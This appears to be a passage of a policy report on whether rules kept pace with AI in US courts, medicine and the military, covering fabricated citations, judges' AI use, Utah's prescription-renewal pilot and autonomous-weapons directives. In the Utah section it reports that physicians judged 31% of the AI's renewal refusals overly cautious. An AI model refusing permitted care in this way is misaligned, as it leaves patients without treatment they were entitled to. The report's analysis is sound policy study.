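Some judges doubt that such orders add anything. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed an AI certificate in November 2023. Seven months later it dropped the idea and reminded lawyers of their existing duties, according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026). The reminder cited the wrong rule, one about bankruptcy appeals, and The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) points out that reading the rule would have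 revealed the mistake. Nothing suggests that AI caused the error. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 for failing to check an AI-assisted brief and not being candid about it.

The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, Utah and four other states, decided that lawyers needed more specific instructions. It proposed a rule on AI in September 2026 and adopted it in November, becoming the first federal appeals court to do so (Keckley, 2026, *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules*). Anyone who signs a filing will certify that a person has independently checked that the cited authorities exist and support the points made, and that the quotations are accurate. Otherwise, the court can strike the filing or dismiss the appeal.

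The first draft applied only to documents prepared with generative AI. After public comments, the court extended the rule to every filing. This design is better because nobody has to define AI or prove that a lawyer used it, and the rule won't go out of date when the tools change.

### Have the rules stopped invented citations?

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it held 1,398. Vaquill reports a total of 2,184 on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 American decisions.

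The database therefore grew by a little over five decisions a day from December to May, and at about the same rate from May to October. The total is still rising quickly, but the growth no longer seems to be accelerating. This is a rough reading, since Charlotin may add a decision long after the court issued it.

These totals can't be used to calculate how often AI misleads lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed. Many entries record only a warning. People representing themselves, who have no professional license to lose, account for 885 of the American entries, compared with 587 that involve a lawyer.

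The figures for American lawyers alone are still worrying. Vaquill counted 14 entries in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Part of the increase must come from wider use of AI, since use roughly quadrupled in the survey of legal occupations over about the same period. But the entries rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, so more users can't explain the whole increase unless each also used AI much more. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting invented cases, which would raise the count even if lawyers were no more careless.

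Penalties may have failed to deter more lawyers partly because they are often small. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and among the 158 with a dollar figure above $1, the median is $3,000. In Mercante, Brodie found a clear violation but imposed no sanction, because Rule 11 leaves that to the judge's discretion. A lawyer who saves hours on every brief might accept that risk. Some recent penalties are much harsher, though. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

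Lawyers may also think they are using a safe tool. Companies sell research systems that look up real legal documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding by Magesh and colleagues that these systems still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. Of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool, Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 that name a product sold to lawyers. Even Grammarly, a proofreading program, appears in the database, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026).

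The database is reassuring in one way, because it records cases in which somebody noticed the problem. It is harder to spot a real case that doesn't support the argument than an invented one. A lawyer could also let a chatbot choose which argument to make, then check every citation carefully. This would satisfy the Tenth Circuit's new rule, even though the software had made the most important decision in the brief.

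### How much may a judge hand over?

Rules for lawyers protect judges from false information but don't specify how much of a ruling a judge may leave to software. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools on July 20, 2025. He later withdrew the order because it contained false information. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a faulty opinion in another case that summer.

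Both judges blamed staff members' use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, and an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT against a policy that the judge had explained but not written down. The litigants found the errors, which the judges had missed.

Nobody has shown that AI chose the winner in either case. But judges already rely on clerks to draft many of their opinions, and when a clerk relies on AI, the judge is even further removed from the reasoning she signs. The clerk also has less reason than a lawyer to fear being caught, because no opposing counsel reviews the draft.

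The federal courts circulated interim guidance 11 days after Wingate's order. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) said the guidance cautions judges against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases. It recommends verifying everything AI produces and considering whether to disclose its use, and reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI's help.

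This is the clearest federal statement on who decides, but it is weak as a rule because it recommends and cautions rather than forbids. The letter lists several penalties for lawyers but none for a judge who ignores the guidance. The office also said it doesn't systematically track action against AI misuse in filings nationally. The courts declined to release the guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, so litigants couldn't see what advice their judge had received. Grassley argued that the Senate confirms judges, "not computer software", and called for formal measures in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

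Other courts had moved sooner or gone further. The guidance for England and Wales, published in December 2023, made judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name and recommended against using AI for legal research or analysis. California's Rule 10.430 requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on matters such as confidentiality, bias and accuracy. The rule is binding, but it covers judges only when they aren't deciding cases. A separate advisory standard covers their decisions.

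Many judges are already using AI. Researchers at Northwestern University sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges, and just over 60% of the 112 who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. About 22% used one weekly or daily. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer. In a 2024 UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and other legal staff in 96 countries, 44% had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organization had provided guidelines or training. Neither result shows how often AI influences who wins a case.

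Higher courts can correct some of the damage. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. It also suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. These litigants could point to an invented case. If an opinion cites only real cases, the losing side may have no way to find out that the judge let AI choose the outcome.

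### An AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The software analyzes the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and signs the final version.

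This is more open than a clerk's unapproved use of a chatbot, because the parties know about the software and have accepted it. It is also limited to cases where nobody has to judge a witness's honesty in person. Automation bias is still a concern, because the human starts with a finished answer. The association could check for it by putting deliberate errors in some drafts to see whether the human catches them.

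Consent is also less meaningful if the stronger party writes the contract. Two construction companies can negotiate over who resolves their disputes, but a consumer who clicks to accept an app's terms usually can't. If AI arbitration spreads to consumer contracts, consumers could agree to it as routinely as they now agree to arbitration.

### Rule 707 stalls

AI can influence a verdict through evidence too. A jury might hear that facial recognition software matched the defendant to a photograph. If an expert witness gives that opinion, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that the methods are reliable. A party might avoid this test by presenting the result through a witness who merely "pressed the button" (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

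Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. The party offering the AI's output would have to show that it helps the jury or judge, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A revised draft from May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as studies showing a low error rate. The party would also have to notify its opponent in advance.

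Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has moved slowly. The committee began studying AI evidence in 2023 and voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to revise the draft and study it further. At that point, the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

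Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that outside experts who spoke to the committee in October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

A few commenters on the draft thought there was no problem yet to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The second group's case for acting soon is stronger, because a defendant convicted partly on an untested match may spend years in prison before the committee has the evidence it wants.

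Waiting is easier to defend for deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images made with AI. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a challenge involving one. The committee has drafted a rule to keep in reserve until the problem grows. Furman explains that rulemaking is slow and the committee wants the text ready. This is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, because the committee can do some of the work before it knows whether it needs the rule. But it saves only the drafting time, since the public would still have to comment on the text.

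### Decisions that still have no clear rule

The biggest omission is that no federal rule requires judges to form their own view of a case before asking AI for one. The interim guidance cautions federal judges against letting AI decide a case, but a judge could ask a chatbot which side has the better argument, read its answer and reach the same view. She may not know herself whether she has delegated the decision. She also has no general duty to tell the parties that she consulted a chatbot, so they can't object.

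At least one state has an older and clearer rule for sentencing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to let the scores determine a sentence. That rule addresses who decides, and it came six years before ChatGPT. But it has the same weakness as the federal "principal basis" test, since a judge could follow almost every score and still comply.

Court staff make smaller decisions that receive even less attention, such as whether a filing meets the formal requirements or how urgently a judge should see it. Software that sorts these filings may affect which people a judge hears from in time. The interim guidance encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff and judges may use approved tools, but each court can choose whether to.

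The European Union's AI Act treats AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, but the EU has postponed its duties for such systems. In the United States, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) created an 18-member standing committee on November 24, 2026, to study AI in the courts and recommend safeguards. The committee can only advise, so the justices will still have to decide whether judges may ask a chatbot which side should win a case.

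## Did medicine's rules come before AI made clinical decisions?

Medicine started with an advantage over the courts. Doctors, like lawyers, had long-standing professional duties, but medicine also had a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that could keep a product off the market until its maker produced evidence. Whether a rule came before the AI it governs depends largely on how the AI reached patients.

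| How AI reaches care | Use began | Main rule | Who decides under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, such as software that reads scans | 1995, for the first device on the FDA's AI list | Federal device law of 1976 | Depends on the device |
| General chatbots | After November 2022 | Existing duties, plus guidance from April 2024 | The physician |
| Software behind insurers' denials | By the early 2010s | Older state laws, plus a California law on AI from January 2025 | A physician or other qualified clinician |
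| Prescription renewals in Utah | December 2025 | Agreement signed in October 2025 | A physician at first, later the AI |
| Therapy chatbots | Before 2025 | Nevada and Illinois laws from mid-2025 | A licensed professional |

### Devices need permission first

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. On an earlier version of the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, 1,195 of 1,247 had been cleared this way, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The agency authorized ten AI devices in the first ten years and 253 in 2024.

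By September 2026, the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* had 1,614 devices, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The list could miss some that do, because the FDA only encouraged companies to disclose their use of language models in the 2025 edition. About 76% of the devices are for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Being listed means a company may sell the device, so the total doesn't show how many hospitals use one.

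The FDA can also approve full delegation. In 2018 it authorized software now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Before authorizing it, the FDA saw results from the developer's test on about 900 patients in primary care, in which the software caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease.

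In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, to reduce the delay from reviewing updates. The company describes each change it expects to make, such as retraining the software on scans from a new machine, and explains how it will test the result. If it follows the plan, it can update the device without returning to the FDA. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so a company couldn't normally use a plan to turn software that advises radiologists into software that replaces them.

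The bigger gap in device regulation dates from 2016, when Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software can't analyze medical images. It must support a health professional who can review the basis for its recommendations, and the maker must not intend the professional to rely primarily on those recommendations. Congress therefore had a rule about who decides six years before ChatGPT. But the rule depends on what the maker intends, and a busy doctor may not open any of the supporting evidence, even when all of it is available.

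On January 6, 2026, the FDA loosened its reading of this exemption. Its 2022 guidance had warned that people are more prone to automation bias when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate". The agency didn't define that term, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It also didn't ask for public comments, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

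In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington disagrees that this is a fundamental deregulatory shift, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies. Covington is probably right about the guidance as a whole, but the FDA has relaxed its policy on single recommendations, which its earlier guidance treated as a particular risk.

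### Note-writers and chatbots arrived without permission

Doctors can also use AI that no regulator has reviewed. One of the fastest-spreading tools is the ambient scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the medical note, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Software that only handles paperwork is generally not regulated as a medical device.

The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,200 physicians in late 2024 and found that 66% used AI for at least one task, up from 38% a year earlier. Paperwork was the most common use, with 21% using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Nearly half chose stronger oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust in AI.

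The benefits of scribes look modest so far. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by nearly 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits and reported that drafts occasionally contained significant errors, including omissions.

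Other people make decisions based on a scribe's note, even though the note itself isn't a decision. If a scribe leaves out the chest pain that a patient mentioned, the next doctor may never ask about it. Insurers and regulators also worry that scribes inflate bills by documenting more diagnoses, Straight Arrow News reports.

Chatbots come closer to the decision itself. OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers clinical questions from the medical literature, said in 2025 that more than 40% of American physicians logged in daily. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 12% who told the American Medical Association in 2024 that they used AI to help with diagnosis. Use may have grown quickly, and many questions are probably simple ones about doses or guidelines, but the company also benefits from reporting a high number.

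Physicians' existing duties covered their use of chatbots from the start, just as Rule 11 covered lawyers' use. But opposing lawyers read court filings and have a strong motive to look for invented cases, while nobody has the same motive to check a diagnosis. The patient's record also may not show that a chatbot contributed to the diagnosis.

### Who signs an insurer's denial?

California already required a qualified clinician to make denials on medical grounds when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. The state's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, applies this principle to AI. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that. The insurer also has to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, and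 can't rely solely on data about groups of patients.

The requirement to use individual information is an improvement, because a regulator can check whether the insurer had it. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many denials one physician can sign in a day. It also doesn't cover many health plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills directly, because federal law largely stops states from regulating those plans.

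The federal government has brought AI into similar decisions in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to review requests for advance approval of certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Traditional Medicare had rarely required such approval. A doctor can skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

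From its first day, WISeR has let software support an approval but required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny. However, that clinician works for a company that earns a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. The company can therefore profit from the AI's wrongful denials, which the clinician is supposed to catch.

### Utah's pilot in detail

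Utah regulators planned from the start to remove the doctor from individual decisions. They signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service began in December, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The rule therefore came about two months before the first use.

The signed text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), settles the conflicting accounts of Phase Two. Physicians must review every decision for the 1,000 patients who follow the first 250, but only after the AI has acted. In Phase Three, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

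The state has since made it harder to leave the first phase. Physicians must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to Phase Two, and the office must approve the move, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before all the drugs reach Phase Two. Counting each group separately also means that safe renewals of blood-pressure pills can't qualify antidepressants for lighter review.

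Even so, 250 reviews can reveal only fairly common problems. If reviewers find no dangerous errors in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.24%, or about one in 400, for 1,250. A mistake that harms one patient in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed in both phases.

The choice of drugs therefore matters a great deal. The pilot excludes controlled substances and injectables, and it limits how many renewals patients can have before they must see a clinician. Utah later removed two drugs from the original list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

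The early results look fairly good, with caveats. Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it recommended renewal. This is a lenient measure, because a case counts against the AI only if both physicians object. Physicians also considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help patients who were refused unnecessarily, but the early results would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use. A third-party security test also found weaknesses that someone deliberately trying to trick the system could exploit, though the state thought its safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users.

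The state requires companies in its pilots to insure themselves against harm caused by their AI. The position of the physician named on the prescription is less clear. The state says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, it promised not to discipline clinicians who rely on the AI if they serve only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue over a bad renewal.

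Nobody has settled whether Doctronic needs federal approval. Its executives regard the service as medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Some experts think it is a medical device. The exemption for decision-support software doesn't seem to apply, because patients use Doctronic directly. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, said the FDA would reach its own conclusion.

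Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and Utah had to decide whether to extend it. HealthDay reported on November 4 that the state had kept the program, although this may refer to its earlier refusal to suspend it. The state's interest in AI care is growing. Utah officials asked the medical board for help evaluating about 40 new proposals in a presentation titled *Healthcare AI*.

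Some states have moved in the opposite direction on therapy. Since July 2025, Nevada has barred companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Illinois went further in August 2025, forbidding AI from making therapeutic decisions independently or conducting therapy with clients, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work. Utah instead chose disclosure and privacy rules for mental health chatbots.

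These laws came after people had begun confiding in chatbots, and they mainly restrict services offered as therapy. Someone in Chicago can still ask a general chatbot for advice about depression, and may lose a safeguard even though no institution decided to delegate decisions to AI.

### Why medical boards hold the physician responsible

State medical boards license and discipline doctors. In April 2024 their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted guidance on AI. Under this guidance, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. She should understand the tool's limits and be able to explain why she followed or rejected its advice.

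Medical boards keep responsibility with the physician mainly because they can suspend a doctor's license but have no such power over a software company. This also gives patients somebody to complain about and doesn't require a new definition of AI. The drawback, which Green identified in government, is that the person blamed may have had little chance to catch the error.

The guidance doesn't bind state boards, and legislatures have since imposed some of the binding duties. Since September 2025, Texas physicians who use AI for diagnosis have had to tell patients and review the records it creates, under standards set by the Texas Medical Board. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label AI-written messages about a patient's health. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt, though in practice a quick glance could be enough.

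Utah's experience shows that a board may have little control when another part of the state government wants to move faster. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that it should have agreed on its letter of protest in a public meeting. Relations have since improved, and the board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office and comments on new proposals.

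The state is also considering whether AI could eventually hold something like a physician's license, after an FDA evaluation and a monitored "digital residency". The Cicero Institute, a think tank, has drafted a bill that would license AI services as a new type of healthcare provider. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require insurance equivalent to malpractice cover and preserve a patient's right to human review. Such a license would end the fiction that a physician made a decision she never saw. But it would make it much easier for companies to offer care without physicians, so legislators would first have to decide which treatments the license should never cover.

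### How malpractice law can slow AI and later compel it

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, the care a reasonably competent doctor would have given, and that this caused an injury. As long as few doctors use AI for a decision, following its unusual advice is risky, because a doctor whose patient is harmed has to explain why she departed from what her colleagues do. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) concluded in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that this encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm decisions they would have made anyway.

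The incentive reverses once using the tool becomes the standard of care, and courts can require a practice before the profession adopts it. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Other courts have rarely followed that decision, so professional custom will probably matter more for AI than rulings like this one.

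Liability could push doctors toward agreeing with AI well before that point. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,300 people to judge hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, including one who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% thought he had failed in his duty to the patient. The share was 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and he had disagreed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. These weren't real juries, but a radiologist who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when she believes they are wrong.

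Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic's insurance policy holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. If companies use such insurance to pay for their software's errors, doctors will have less reason to resist using the software. This arrangement may be fairer than blaming a physician who never saw the case, but it removes some of the caution that arguments about slow adoption rely on.

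It also makes delegation harder to reverse. A hospital that switches off a tool after it has become standard could face lawsuits over every error the tool might have caught. Legislatures could prepare now by providing that a doctor isn't negligent merely for overriding AI if she documents a clinical reason. They would have to word this carefully, because it could also protect a doctor who routinely ignores good warnings and types in the same excuse each time.

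## Are military rules keeping ahead of military use?

Unlike the courts, the US military had a rule about machine decisions years before it needed one. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012. More than 13 years later, such weapons were "not yet in widespread development", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

But that head start offers less protection than it seems to. Militaries already use software that recommends targets for a person to approve, and the directive barely covers it. The department that must follow the directive can also rewrite it.

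### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the technology is. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published on a department website, reported that the directive kept the core of the 2012 policy.

| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Extra review by senior officials |
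|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Autonomous, with supervision | Watches and can stop an attack | Yes, with exceptions such as defending a base or ship against incoming missiles |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

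US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. It requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that the "appropriate" level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon. For example, a commander might decide that a weapon may attack tanks in a certain valley for two hours, then launch it and let it find the tanks.

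In that example, the commander still decides where, when and why to use force, but delegates the choice of each target. Whether she still has real authority depends on how predictably the weapon behaves, so the directive relies heavily on testing. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. They check, among other things, that it will stay within the intended time and area, that operators can switch it off, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review, which helps keep the rule from going out of date.

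It is hard to tell how well the review works. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through it, and in January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or developers had avoided it by leaving target selection to a person. Either would suggest that the rule was restraining delegation. It is also possible that weapons had been reviewed in secret.

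The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". By law, the department must tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver or change to the directive, and must report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These laws help Congress find out what the department has decided, but they don't require the department to get Congress's consent.

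### The gap for software that recommends targets

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that isn't a weapon system. A program on a headquarters computer that ranks targets could fall under the last exclusion, in which case it wouldn't need the senior review. If the same program is part of a weapon, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review either, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting the targets.

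An operator who approves every recommendation within seconds still formally selects each target, so the weapon stays in the category that gets less scrutiny. The civilian "principal basis" test has a similar weakness.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that directs drones and missiles, because that is where the decision to strike is increasingly made. The Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting system that the Pentagon made a formal program in March 2026, is a likely candidate for more scrutiny. But the proposed definition covers software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so, read literally, it would still exclude a system that requires a person to click "approve".

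A provision in a House defense bill would come closer to closing the gap. It would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This wording would avoid arguments over whether the person or the software made the decision, although the Pentagon would still choose what the guidelines require. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July.

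### The order to speed up

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give staff the most advanced models without delay. It also requires rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable for how their units use AI.

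NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline or what any new text changes. The Pentagon has revised other guidance on targeting without announcing it, so a lack of publicity wouldn't prove that the directive is unchanged.

An annual review could keep the directive from becoming obsolete, but it also gives officials a chance each year to weaken it. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns clients that the update could radically change the American approach.

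The memorandum also immediately replaced the previous administration's guidance on AI in national security, but allowed 90 days for a new policy on governing it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

In April 2026, the Pentagon made an unannounced update to its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes a future shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

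The Pentagon told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict a doctrine that prepares for change. Some targeting experts think more automation could prevent mistakes, for instance by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine.

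The department is also reducing delays for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memorandum reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and generally finish legal reviews within 10 days. Anyone who denies a request must document the reasons. Speed is easier to defend here because these weapons attack drones instead of people, but officials may find it easier to approve a request than to justify a refusal.

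Some new Pentagon rules favor caution over speed. Since September 8, 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also treat AI-written code as unverified.

### Office chatbots and a drone command

Procurement has not kept chatbots out of the military. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, launched in December 2025 and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

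Most of them probably use it for paperwork, and the total, like the civilian figures, doesn't measure delegation. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to have put any of the most advanced general models inside an autonomous weapon. But office use can still affect the use of force. A staff officer might use the same chatbot to shorten a maintenance report and to summarize intelligence about a building, and that summary could influence a strike even though nobody would call the chatbot a weapon.

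Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command is closer to the use of force. He announced it on September 30, 2026, saying that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A four-star officer will lead the command. The United States has 11 such combatant commands and created the most recent in 2019.

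A memorandum of November 30 set the schedule, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported:

- By December 4, 2026, send instructions to the armed forces and direct them on new careers in robotics.
- By December 31, 2026, discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress.
- By January 7, 2027, send the president a nominee for commander.
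- By October 1, 2027, reach an initial ability to operate.

Creating the command requires a change in the law, which is one thing that might slow it down. But if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memorandum.

The command makes dependence on AI more likely, although it doesn't by itself hand over decisions, since many drones have a human pilot. Once thousands of people have careers in robotic warfare and a senior general has a budget to defend, cutting back would be difficult even if the weapons proved hard to control. Funding may also grow quickly. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon body that buys drones, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The administration asked for about $54 billion for it in fiscal year 2027, 240 times as much.

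### Anthropic's two limits

Where the law sets no limits, a supplier can try to set its own. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic says the military has used its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The military reportedly also used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

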